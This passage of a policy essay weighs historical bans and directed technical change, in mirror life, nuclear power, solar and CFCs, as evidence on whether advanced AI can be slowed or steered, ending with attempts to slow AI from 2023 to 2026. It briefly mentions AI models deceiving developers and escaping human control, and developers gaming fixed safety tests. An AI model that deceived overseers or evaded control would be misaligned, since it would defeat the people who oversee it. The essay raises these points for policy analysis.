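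Other countries abandoned nuclear power more deliberately. Italian voters turned against it in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of those voting rejected a government plan to revive nuclear power. Germany decided to phase out its plants after the same accident and closed the last in April 2023. One study cited by AI Impacts estimates that closing half the German plants cost \$3.4 billion a year in higher operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. The estimated benefits, from reduced nuclear waste and accident risk, were \$0.2 billion.

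France, by contrast, got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, so it is hard to argue that Germany and Italy gave up something worthless. The comparison also shows that a country can do without a useful technology for decades without being forced to follow a neighbour that benefits from it. But France's advantage was a few per cent of an electricity bill, whereas Barnett and colleagues expect AI to give its adopters a decisive advantage.

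The American restraint is now weakening because of AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025), technology firms are among the main backers of a nuclear revival because they need electricity for data centres. Jamison's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (2026) also attributes their sudden enthusiasm to AI's demand for power. The restraint lasted while electricity was plentiful, but it may not last now that rich firms need much more of it.

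### The attempt to prevent mirror life

Most of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and other microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it, so if one escaped from a laboratory, it could spread through people, animals and plants.

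In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life and published a 299-page technical report on the danger. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had once seen making such an organism as a long-term goal, but changed their minds because of their own analysis. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would need a large investment.

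Other organisations soon followed. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they wouldn't fund attempts to create mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. In a statement quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, signatories at a 2025 biotechnology conference said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution.

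So far, the restrictions on mirror biology are mostly promises and recommendations. The main British research funder only added the field to its guidance on research that could be misused. One biosecurity expert said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't imposed an immediate moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, in the hope that governments would later take stronger action. Meanwhile, BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts of mirror life, including enzymes.

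It is too early to call this a success, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026 even if everyone had tried. But it shows that researchers can turn against their own project before it works. That was relatively easy because no company was earning money from mirror bacteria, and scientists could go on studying individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs. Companies already earn a great deal from AI, and its benefits are harder to separate from its dangers because both come from making models more capable.

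### Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban

Sandberg compares the successes with attempts that failed or only partly worked. American export controls on strong encryption failed because anyone could copy the code and send it over the internet. Canada banned margarine in 1886, largely to please its dairy industry, but gave up in 1949. Governments have spent decades and enormous sums trying to suppress recreational drugs, which remain widespread. After the United States stopped federal funding in 1996 for research that destroyed human embryos, private donors and some state governments paid for stem-cell research instead.

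He concludes that bans can work under three conditions:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
- Few people want it.
- A single authority makes the decision and enforces it.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret, when they have strong incentives to do so, and when many parties are involved. Sandberg adds that "none of the bans have been watertight".

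The table below applies his conditions to the cases above. The last three columns are rough judgements and not Sandberg's own.

| Technology | Result so far | Visible infrastructure or use? | Little demand? | Single authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed case | No | Yes | No |
| Heritable gene editing | One known experimenter | No | Partly | No |
| Weather warfare | Abandoned | Partly | Yes | No |
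| Blinding lasers | Not adopted, but dazzling lasers exist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons | Limited, with a huge secret breach | No | Partly | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Limited to about ten states | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear power in the US | Growth stopped for decades | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong encryption | Controls failed | No | No | No |

Encryption meets none of the conditions, while every technology that people restrained meets at least one, if only partly. This fits Sandberg's theory, but he derived the conditions from many of the same cases, so it isn't an independent test. The table also suggests that a ban doesn't need all three conditions, since nuclear weapons spread slowly even though many governments wanted them and no single authority was in charge.

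The kind of success a restriction had was related to demand for the technology. Bans prevented or nearly prevented technologies that few people wanted, while controls on those that governments badly wanted, such as nuclear weapons, limited their spread after somebody had built them.

Sandberg also observes that banning a technology affects research and commercial development more than it affects use, because most researchers and companies obey the law and want funding and respect. Drug prohibition didn't stop people from taking drugs, but it drastically reduced scientific research on them. A ban on training more capable AI might similarly restrain the companies now doing it, even if it could do little about models people already have.

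### Can governments still see who is building AI?

Frontier AI meets Sandberg's first condition better than most of the technologies in the table. Training a leading model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, and Heninger points out that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. But Korzekwa notes that, while it soon becomes clear when somebody is building a nuclear plant, it may be hard to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see what the chips are doing.

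The infrastructure may also become smaller, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today and the requirement kept halving at that rate, it would take about 3,000 chips after three and a half years, and after ten years about three chips, too few for any inspector to find.

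This calculation probably overstates the problem for a ban, because a ban would slow the research that makes training cheaper. Heninger expects that progress to slow dramatically as money and talent move to other industries. If the requirement halved only every three years, it would still be about 10,000 chips after a decade. A ban that limited only the size of models would therefore become ineffective much sooner than one that also slowed research into cheaper training.

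The leading downloadable models are currently four to six months behind the best models, but they also come from well-funded companies with large computing centres, so the gap does not show that training runs have become invisible. It measures how quickly finished abilities become available to everybody, and a short gap makes it harder to keep an existing model out of the wrong hands. The falling cost of training is a better guide to whether a more capable model can be stopped, because it indicates how cheaply a small group could train a leading model from scratch. On these figures, large training runs would probably remain visible for at least several years.

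### Strong demand and many decision-makers

AI clearly does not meet the test of low demand. Sandberg himself writes of its "immense desirability" and thinks making AI safe is more plausible than banning it. Microsoft had put \$10 billion into OpenAI by early 2023. Companies also want AI enough to help revive nuclear power, which the public had resisted for decades.

Demand also depends on what people think they are getting. Grace argues that if superintelligence would destroy the people who built it, no economic force would push anyone to build it knowingly. Companies want an AI that does what they ask, so if governments and investors became convinced that nobody could yet build a superintelligence that did, demand for it could fall even while demand for ordinary AI stayed high. But this requires strong agreement about a danger that experts still dispute, and a company that thought its own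 methods were safer than everyone else's would still want to go ahead.

Decisions about AI are also spread among several companies and at least two powerful governments. Sandberg describes a problem that arises even if all of them mean well, which he and Bostrom call the unilateralist's curse. Anyone who wrongly judges a dangerous action to be safe can take it, and so decide for the whole world. Suppose each decision-maker independently has a 5% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 23% with five decision-makers and 92% with fifty. If training became cheap enough for many more groups to build advanced AI, there would be more decision-makers and the infrastructure would be harder to see.

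The chip supply chain might partly make up for the lack of a single authority. Nielsen notes that the United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict its sales to China, and similar limits were in force in 2024. A few governments acting together could probably use such pressure to slow everyone, including themselves, but so far they have used it to slow a rival. Some of the governments with the most control over the chip supply are also among the keenest to have advanced AI.

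AI most resembles nuclear weapons in having visible infrastructure, strong demand and many decision-makers. History suggests that this combination is more likely to lead to slower development by fewer countries than to complete prevention. The comparison is weakened by a difference in users. Powerful governments were the main customers for nuclear weapons, while AI has hundreds of millions of ordinary users who might resist losing improvements to it.

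### Has anyone given up something as valuable as AI?

One objection to these precedents is that none of the technologies was worth as much as AI could be. A reader commenting on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that AI's economic benefits are far easier to realise than those of nuclear power, because a company can train and sell a model within a year and might recover its costs a few years later. Policymakers would therefore find it harder to win support for strict rules.

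People have forgone technologies with very large estimated value. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth \$1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and cost \$1–10 billion a year. It puts a similar value on deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines sooner, and estimates that the delay led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. By comparison, Korzekwa put annual funding for AI at about \$100 billion in 2023.

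But these are benefits to society as a whole, and no company could have collected more than a small part of them. A drug company that brought its vaccine to market a month earlier might have saved many lives without selling many more doses. Korzekwa admits that he can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to \$10 billion or \$1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that they are examples of resisting temptation. Geoengineering may also have only been postponed, because the damage from global warming is not yet bad enough to make governments try it. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so this is a strong objection to comparing these cases with AI.

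One reply is that people often don't know a technology's value until restraint has ended. Nobody in 1978 could have been sure how much cheap nuclear electricity would be worth to data centres in 2026. Heninger similarly argues that policymakers don't know that AI will deliver vast wealth on a timescale they care about. They have only been told that it will, and backers of other technologies have made similar promises.

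The other reply is that restraint can lower a technology's commercial value. Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but Nielsen answers that this potential depends partly on public sentiment. Opponents of nuclear power raised its cost until some kinds of reactor were no longer worth developing. If they had failed, a critic could not now say that those reactors never had much potential.

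This can continue for decades because technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. In the early years of nuclear power, each doubling of total capacity reduced construction costs by a roughly constant fraction. After about 1970, rising regulation and opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Geoengineering has a similar problem. Opponents of small experiments say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but researchers can't find out whether it is safe without experiments.

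Both replies weaken the objection as a general law, but they help much less with AI, because it has already attracted vast investment and many researchers have built their careers on it. Opponents of geoengineering only had to discourage a small field from studying it, and even that taboo was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years. Public opinion could still make advanced AI less profitable, for instance through strict liability or expensive safety rules, but it would have to reduce profits that companies can already see.

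### Missing cases and hidden violations

Successful restraint is easy to overlook. One of Maas's examples is Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It never got past the design stage, and few people have heard of it. Maas also thinks historians too readily assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could.

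Sometimes, though, the technology was impractical. Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments gave up because of cost as well as danger. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. These cases show that governments abandon disappointing projects, but they are not evidence that governments would abandon a successful one. The list would be much shorter without the cases that owed more to cost or bureaucratic infighting than to fear of harm.

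A ban that failed in secret can be mistaken for a success. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for years while the treaty banning such weapons seemed to be working. Other violations may remain undiscovered, most likely those involving technologies that are easy to hide. The record may therefore overstate the success of bans on laboratory biology, but it is probably more reliable for reactors and large rockets.

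A large share of Maas's examples of abandoned weapons were American or Soviet projects from the Cold War, when those two governments controlled most of the relevant research and each could cancel a project by itself. Counting each cancelled missile or bomb as a separate precedent therefore makes the evidence look broader than it is.

Finally, most of the restraint is recent. Heninger says the historical evidence is mainly for worldwide pauses of about fifty years, which he thinks is useful for judging whether a hundred-year pause could work, but not much use for judging a thousand-year one. The precedents are encouraging for a ten-year delay but are weak evidence about whether a permanent ban would last, since several of the successes are less than a lifetime old and nuclear power is already coming back.

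## Evidence that the direction of technology can be changed

Opponents of nuclear power held it back mainly by making it expensive. Economists study this more generally as directed technical change, the theory that prices, subsidies and regulation influence which technologies people invent. Most of their evidence comes from energy, where prices have swung widely and governments have intervened often. Inventors there clearly respond to money, usually within a few years. It is much less certain that prices, subsidies and regulation would steer AI in the same way.

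### Why inventors follow profit

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when something becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu made this idea part of modern growth theory in papers published in 1998 and 2002. In his framework, inventors favour products that sell for more (the price effect) and products that more people use (the market-size effect). These effects often conflict because scarce things tend to be expensive.

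Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the idea to clean and dirty energy. A later review, by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, writes the expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, as

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}=\frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{L_c}{L_d}\,\frac{A_c}{A_d}.$$

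Here $\eta$ is the chance that a research project succeeds, $p$ is the price of the product, $L$ is the number of workers who make it (a measure of market size), $A$ is the current quality of the technology, and $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the ratio is above 1, researchers choose clean energy. The ratio includes the last term because inventors build on earlier work, so a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one.

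When clean and dirty energy can easily replace each other, the field that is already ahead attracts more research and gets further ahead. Economists call this path dependence. A government can counteract it with a subsidy $q$ for clean research or a tax $\tau$ on dirty energy. If research is equally productive in both fields, and leaving out a small correction, the ratio becomes

$$(1+q)(1+\tau)^{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{\beta(\varepsilon-1)},$$

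where $\varepsilon$ measures how readily buyers switch. At $\varepsilon=3$, making dirty energy 1% more expensive relative to clean energy cuts its relative use by about 3%.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 3, $\beta$ is two-thirds, and clean technology is half as good as dirty technology. Clean research then earns 40% as much as dirty research, and the government needs either a research subsidy of about 150% or a tax of 36% to make the two earn the same. If it waits until clean technology is only a quarter as good, it needs a subsidy of about 535% or a tax of 85%. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that delay is costly.

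They also find that the policy can be temporary if clean and dirty energy are close substitutes. Once clean technology is ahead, path dependence keeps researchers working on it without being paid to. If buyers switch less readily, the policy has to be permanent, and if people need clean and dirty energy together, only an end to economic growth prevents an environmental disaster.

The best policy in the model combines a tax with a research subsidy. The tax reduces pollution now. The subsidy pays researchers for the help their work gives to later inventors, which the market doesn't reward.

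### Oil shocks, fuel taxes and carbon permits

The oil crises of the 1970s gave economists an early chance to test whether expensive energy leads to more energy inventions. Popp did this in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, using American patents from 1970 to 1994. Across eleven technologies, a 1% rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by about 0.35%, and more than half of the effect came within five years (summarised in Popp (2003), *Lessons From Patents*). At that rate, doubling the price raises patenting by 28%.

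Some fields reacted much faster. Inventors applied for 10 American solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. But patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, since inventors make the easier improvements first. A constant incentive may therefore produce less and less invention.

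Popp used average American energy prices, which varied only from year to year, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of prices from other economic changes at the time. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, avoided this problem by comparing car firms. General Motors depends more on American buyers and Toyota more on Japanese ones, so a change in one country's fuel tax affects them differently. For each firm, the researchers averaged fuel prices across countries, weighted by where the firm had patented before the study period. They then counted the firm's valuable patents, defined as those filed in Europe, Japan and the United States.

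Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report that a 10% higher fuel price led to roughly 10% more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and 5% fewer for combustion engines. Patents for making combustion engines more efficient, which the researchers call grey, rose by about 3%. The researchers also found path dependence. Firms were more likely to work on clean cars if they had done so before, or if their inventors lived in countries where other companies were working on them.

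The European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, allowed an even cleaner comparison. It makes large plants surrender a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, but exempts small ones. In the steel industry, for example, it covers only plants that can produce more than 2.5 tonnes an hour. So two firms of similar size and research history can face different rules if one has bigger plants. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) matched such firms and compared their patents before and after 2005.

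Over its first five years, the carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by 36.2% among the 3,428 regulated firms that could be matched, or 9.1% across all of the roughly 5,500 regulated firms in the data. But these firms held few of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the market raised the total by less than 1%. It accounted for only about 2% of the surge in low-carbon patenting after 2005.

The incentive was weak. A permit cost about €10 on average between 2005 and 2009 and was often nearly worthless. Power firms could also cut emissions by running gas plants more and coal plants less, which was easier than inventing something. Calel and Dechezleprêtre find no sign that the extra low-carbon work displaced other research. So a policy can increase regulated firms' low-carbon work by a third and hardly affect the direction of technology as a whole.

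Stricter rules have had larger effects. The Montreal Protocol has restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since 1989. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite a study by Eugenie Dugoua, who compared patents on possible CFC substitutes with patents on similar molecules that the agreement didn't affect. She found that the agreement increased patents on the possible substitutes by 400%. The early limits were modest, but the new substitutes made further cuts cheaper, and governments then agreed to a series of stricter limits.

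### What patent counts leave out

Some inventors keep their work secret, and most patents have little commercial value. A company may even patent something that nobody ever uses. A rise in patents is therefore good evidence that people are working on a problem but weaker evidence that they are solving it.

Researchers can also measure invention by looking at the products on sale. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) studied the energy efficiency of home appliances such as air conditioners in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*. They associated between a quarter and a half of the improvement over two decades with the rise in energy prices since 1973. A sizeable part of the rest seems unrelated to prices or regulation. This suggests that incentives can speed up improvement, but that researchers who credit a policy with all the improvement that followed it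 will overstate its effect.

Patent counts also don't show changes in what the inventions do. Before 1990, most new American coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Engineers made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody gained from exceeding 90%. A 1990 law introduced tradable permits that rewarded every extra tonne removed. Popp found that engineers then patented fewer scrubber inventions, but the new ones improved removal, and in 1995 power companies installed eleven scrubbers that removed at least 95%.

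Dugoua and Gerarden, in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, used changes in natural gas prices to study how individual inventors of clean electricity technology respond to higher rewards. Most of the response came from people already in the field. Higher rewards brought in fewer newcomers than their past contribution would suggest. If AI safety is similar, funding alone will achieve less than funding combined with training new researchers.

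### Solar power

Solar panels cost more than \$100 per watt in today's money in the mid-1970s and well under \$1 by the early 2020s. Governments paid for much of solar power's growth in between, through Japanese support for rooftop panels in the 1990s, guaranteed prices for solar electricity in Germany from 2000, and state backing for Chinese factories. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite a study of 19 European countries between 1980 and 2007, which found that guaranteed prices increased solar patenting. Another study they cite found that general requirements to use renewable energy mostly helped wind power, which was already closer to competing with fossil fuels, while solar power needed its own subsidies.

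Subsidies can lower costs even without a breakthrough, because manufacturers learn as they build. A common estimate is that the price of solar panels falls by about a fifth each time the total number ever made doubles. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price takes a little over ten doublings, or more than a thousand times as many panels. Private buyers had little reason to buy the early, expensive panels.

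Drago considers renewable energy one of history's most profound examples of differential technology development. People noticed the harm from fossil fuels, saw an alternative that couldn't yet compete, and supported it until it could. He uses the case against Barnett and colleagues, who argue that people can't change the order of invention, and it is good evidence for his view. Solar prices would presumably have fallen somewhat without government subsidies, since chipmakers were also learning to process silicon, but we can't observe how far.

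The shift took about forty years, though, from the jump in solar patents to the time when panels could compete widely with coal and gas. Cheap solar power also did not by itself end the use of coal, which reached a new world record in 2024. Displacing some coal plants still reduces climate damage, but this kind of partial success might not be enough for AI.

### Safety, defence and substitution

A 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turns this kind of steering into a general principle, which Sandberg sets out. Funders and governments should look at technologies as a portfolio, ask how each one changes the dangers of the others, and try to alter their relative timing. Three kinds of technology are worth having early:

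- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Interpretability tools that let developers detect deception inside a model would be an AI example.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is but protect people from it. AI that finds and repairs software flaws before attackers can use them belongs here.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit in a less dangerous way. A narrow system that only designs proteins might give medical researchers much of what they would want from a general AI agent, without the ability to make and pursue plans of its own.

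The order in which technologies arrive can matter a lot, even if they all arrive eventually. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long ocean voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas after Europeans arrived. He also points out that the first technology to arrive tends to attract investment and shape the standards and laws for later ones, so its lead can outlast the policy that created it.

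Nielsen points out that brain–computer interfaces, like the missile shield, are hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Some people see them as a defence because they might help humans keep up with AI, while others fear that governments or companies might use them to control people. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who vaccinates his own side and then spreads the disease. Nielsen still regards vaccines as protective on balance, but thinks funders should have independent people with different views check such judgements repeatedly.

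Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the best-known programme of this kind, defensive acceleration (d/acc), in November 2023. He wanted developers to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as air filtration, vaccines, secure software and tools for checking whether information is true. He preferred technologies that people can use without handing power to a central authority. He argued that a world in which defence is easy needs less surveillance and coercion to stay safe.

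This addresses one of the main objections to halting AI, that enforcement might require a frightening concentration of power. It would help less against a superintelligence that its own developers can't control, since good air filters and secure software would remove only some of the ways it might do harm. Nielsen also worries that the approach assumes the cure for technology is more technology, and therefore shifts power towards the people who understand and build it.

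### AI that complements workers

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, also an economist, make a separate case for steering in *Power and Progress* (2023). They are concerned more with wages and political power than with catastrophe. They argue that new machines have made ordinary people richer mainly when the machines gave workers new tasks or made them more productive, and that companies now put too much effort into replacing and monitoring workers. AI could instead help a nurse or an electrician do work that currently needs a specialist. Their proposals include subsidizing such tools and ending tax rules that make it cheaper to buy software than to employ people.

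In the equation above, the tax rules raise the profit from one kind of research, and changing them would lower that profit. Barnett and colleagues reply that tools for workers are only a stage. They expect fully automatic systems to be far more competitive in the long run, so they think a temporary subsidy would have no lasting effect. If they are right, AI differs from energy, where clean technology could in principle take over and keep its lead.

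Drago, whose own company builds AI for individual workers, thinks such tools could compete for a long time by making up for what AI does badly. He expects strong demand because people whose jobs are threatened will pay to stay employed. But they need wages to buy the tools, so if automation puts many of them out of work first, the market may shrink until it no longer attracts investment. He therefore thinks intervention should happen now, for much the same reason that delay is harmful in the model of clean and dirty energy.

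A tool that complements workers could still be dangerous. An AI that makes one biologist as productive as ten leaves a human in charge, but the biologist could be working on a weapon. Steering AI towards better jobs and steering it away from catastrophe are different aims, and a subsidy for one may not help with the other.

### How much AI research is about safety

Anyone who wants to steer AI research needs to know where it is going now. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. This figure is old for such a fast-moving field, and it leaves out unpublished work inside companies, where much of the most important research on both safety and capability takes place.

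The energy studies give a rough idea of how much policy could change safety's share of research. If a policy raised safety research by 36%, the effect of the carbon market on regulated firms, a 2% share would become 2.7%. A fivefold increase, like the one for CFC substitutes, would bring it to about 9%. Safety's share of spending may also differ from its share of papers. A company can spend far more on a single training run than on a whole safety team, so safety may account for a much larger share of its staff than of its spending.

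Any such figure depends on what people count as safety. If companies can include commercially useful work, such as training on human ratings, they can report a higher share without changing what they do. A subsidy for safety research would then partly pay for work they were going to do anyway.

### Why AI is harder to steer than energy

Governments can tax carbon because it is measurable and every tonne does about the same harm, but nobody can measure the danger of an AI model this way. A government could tax computing power instead, but the same chips can search for new medicines, test a model for deception or train a more dangerous one. The tax would slow all of these, and would favour safety only if the government exempted or subsidised safety work.

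General-purpose AI systems are also hard to divide into clean and dirty technologies. A firm can stop improving combustion engines and keep improving electric motors because they are different machines. But a language model's ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and its ability to make long plans is useful both for office work and for escaping human control. Developers can restrict who uses these abilities, but it is much harder to improve them only for harmless uses.

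Much safety work resembles the grey patents for cleaner combustion engines. Aghion and colleagues explain that a more efficient engine burns less fuel per mile but also makes driving cheaper, so people drive more, and total emissions may rise or fall. Safety techniques could have a similar effect. If a technique halves the chance that an AI agent causes serious harm in any one task, but customers then trust the agent with three times as many tasks, the expected harm rises by 50%. The technique might also persuade investors to fund a more capable model sooner.

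This doesn't make safety research counterproductive in general. Some of it, such as better tests for dangerous abilities, does little to improve the product. Other work, such as making a model report its own mistakes, improves the product but may reduce the danger by more than the extra use adds. But the example shows why counting safety papers, like counting grey patents, can't tell us whether the total danger is falling.

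The experience with scrubbers suggests that if regulators only require a model to pass a fixed safety test, companies will have good reason to pass it as cheaply as possible, but no reason to make the model safer than the test requires. Rewarding additional safety would avoid this, but it requires a measure that developers can't easily game.

Timing may be the greatest difference. In the energy studies, much of the response to a higher price came within five years. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and at that rate it would grow about 7,000-fold in five years. AI research can probably change direction faster than the car industry, because researchers don't have to rebuild factories and, as Drago notes, only a small number of people push the frontier forward. He reports that one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta and accepted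 only after it reportedly offered half a billion more. Whoever hires or persuades a handful of these people may be able to shift the direction of research.

Public preferences can also change the direction of technology. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite a study of the car industry in which buyers' growing concern for the environment and stronger competition between firms together increased clean innovation as much as a 40% rise in fuel prices would have. AI customers could have a similar effect by choosing safer products, but few of them could tell whether one model is safer than another, whereas car buyers can look up a car's emissions. AI customers also have less reason to pay for safety when most of the harm would fall on other people.

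### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge described a problem that applies to any attempt to steer technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and changing it has become expensive. Sandberg adds that the people affected are rarely aware of a technology when they could influence it most.

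The economic model implies that governments should act early, because path dependence makes delay costly, but the dilemma implies that early action is also the most likely to be mistaken. A government that followed Bostrom's 2002 advice to speed up superintelligence could easily have redirected the field, which was then small, but it might have redirected it the wrong way.

By 2026, people knew much more about how AI systems behave, but companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in them. The history of CFCs suggests that people can still influence a technology at this stage, although the dilemma would predict that their influence is nearly gone. Manufacturers had sold CFCs for decades before chemists discovered in 1974 that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer, and governments still restricted them from 1989. It helped that only a few companies made CFCs and that the same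 companies could sell the substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no comparable substitute to sell.

Collingridge's answer was to keep technologies easy to correct while people learn about them. For AI, this favours reversible decisions. If a company discovers a danger in one of its models, it can withdraw access to the model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Reversibility doesn't help if a system causes a catastrophe before anyone discovers the danger, so it works better against gradual harms than sudden ones.

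### Does steering require the power to stop?

In the standard model of clean energy, a temporary policy can permanently stop one line of research. The model therefore doesn't support the second half of the claim that technology can be steered but not stopped, even though people who make that claim often cite clean energy. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a fixed number of scientists, so everyone who takes up clean research gives up dirty research. If a tax or subsidy is large enough to move all of them, dirty technology stops improving. Once clean technology is ahead, the government can withdraw the policy and dirty technology still won't improve, although people can go on using the dirty machines they already have.

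The effects in actual industries have been smaller. A 10% rise in fuel prices reduced patents for combustion engines by only about 5%. If the same relation held for much larger changes, which is doubtful, fuel would have to become a hundred times as expensive to reduce these patents by 90%. This evidence suggests that ordinary incentives can slow a profitable line of research but are very unlikely to end it.

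The policies also differ in how much they restrict. Subsidies for solar panels didn't restrict anyone, and coal companies kept mining. Their success shows that governments can speed up a technology, but it is little evidence that they can hold one back. Fuel taxes and carbon permits made the harmful activity more expensive. The Montreal Protocol directly restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, which created the market for substitutes. It is therefore the best evidence in this group that governments can steer technology by stopping a harmful activity.

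A defender of the steering thesis could accept all this and propose to steer only by speeding up protective technology, which works when that technology can arrive in time. But some defences take a minimum number of years however much money people spend, because experiments take time or because some steps have to follow others. If the dangerous system would arrive sooner than that, somebody has to delay it by at least the difference. Amodei's 2025 forecasts put reliable interpretability several years after very powerful AI, so they describe such a case unless extra money could close the whole gap.

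Buterin reached a similar conclusion about his own programme. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, in case defensive technology and legal liability for AI developers were not enough. He presented this as a fallback, but it means that the leading advocate of steering technology by accelerating its defensive uses also wanted a way to slow AI down.

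A country that couldn't halt a technology alone may still be able to steer it. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a model in which a large enough country that subsidises clean research also redirects inventors in other countries, because they want to sell to its market. In wind power, a policy at home has twelve times as much effect on a country's inventors as an equal policy abroad, but foreign markets together are so much bigger that their total effect is larger. If the United States or the European Union bought only AI systems that met a demanding safety standard, foreign developers might well work to meet it, but armed forces that wanted AI for their own use wouldn't have that commercial incentive.

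People who think AI can be steered should therefore say how long they think anyone could hold back its most dangerous forms. If they say ten years, they accept that the kind of delay the AI Futures Project proposes is possible, and can object only that it would be unwise or require giving up too much. If they say nobody could delay those forms at all, they can only support subsidies for defence and hope that every defence people need is ready before the dangerous forms arrive.

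## Attempts to slow AI from 2023 to 2026

The history of weapons and energy is only indirect evidence about AI, but since 2023 people have also tried to slow AI itself. By December 2026, the leading companies had paused parts of their work, usually for weeks, but rivals had made no binding agreement to slow down and no government had limited the pace of development.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, with governments imposing a moratorium if companies didn't agree quickly.

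No leading developer stopped, and no government imposed a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, launched his own AI company that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting the letter, not agreeing to its request.

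The letter is good evidence that signatures alone don't slow a competitive industry. It provides little evidence about what governments could have done, because none of them tried to slow AI.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but governments could have spent the six months working out how to inspect data centres, which doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Employees of the leading companies were still asking for tools to do this in 2026.

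### How Amodei came to favour a slower pace

In April 2025, Amodei compared AI to a bus that people could steer but not stop. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. One commentary, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, described the essay as entirely consistent with his previous statements.

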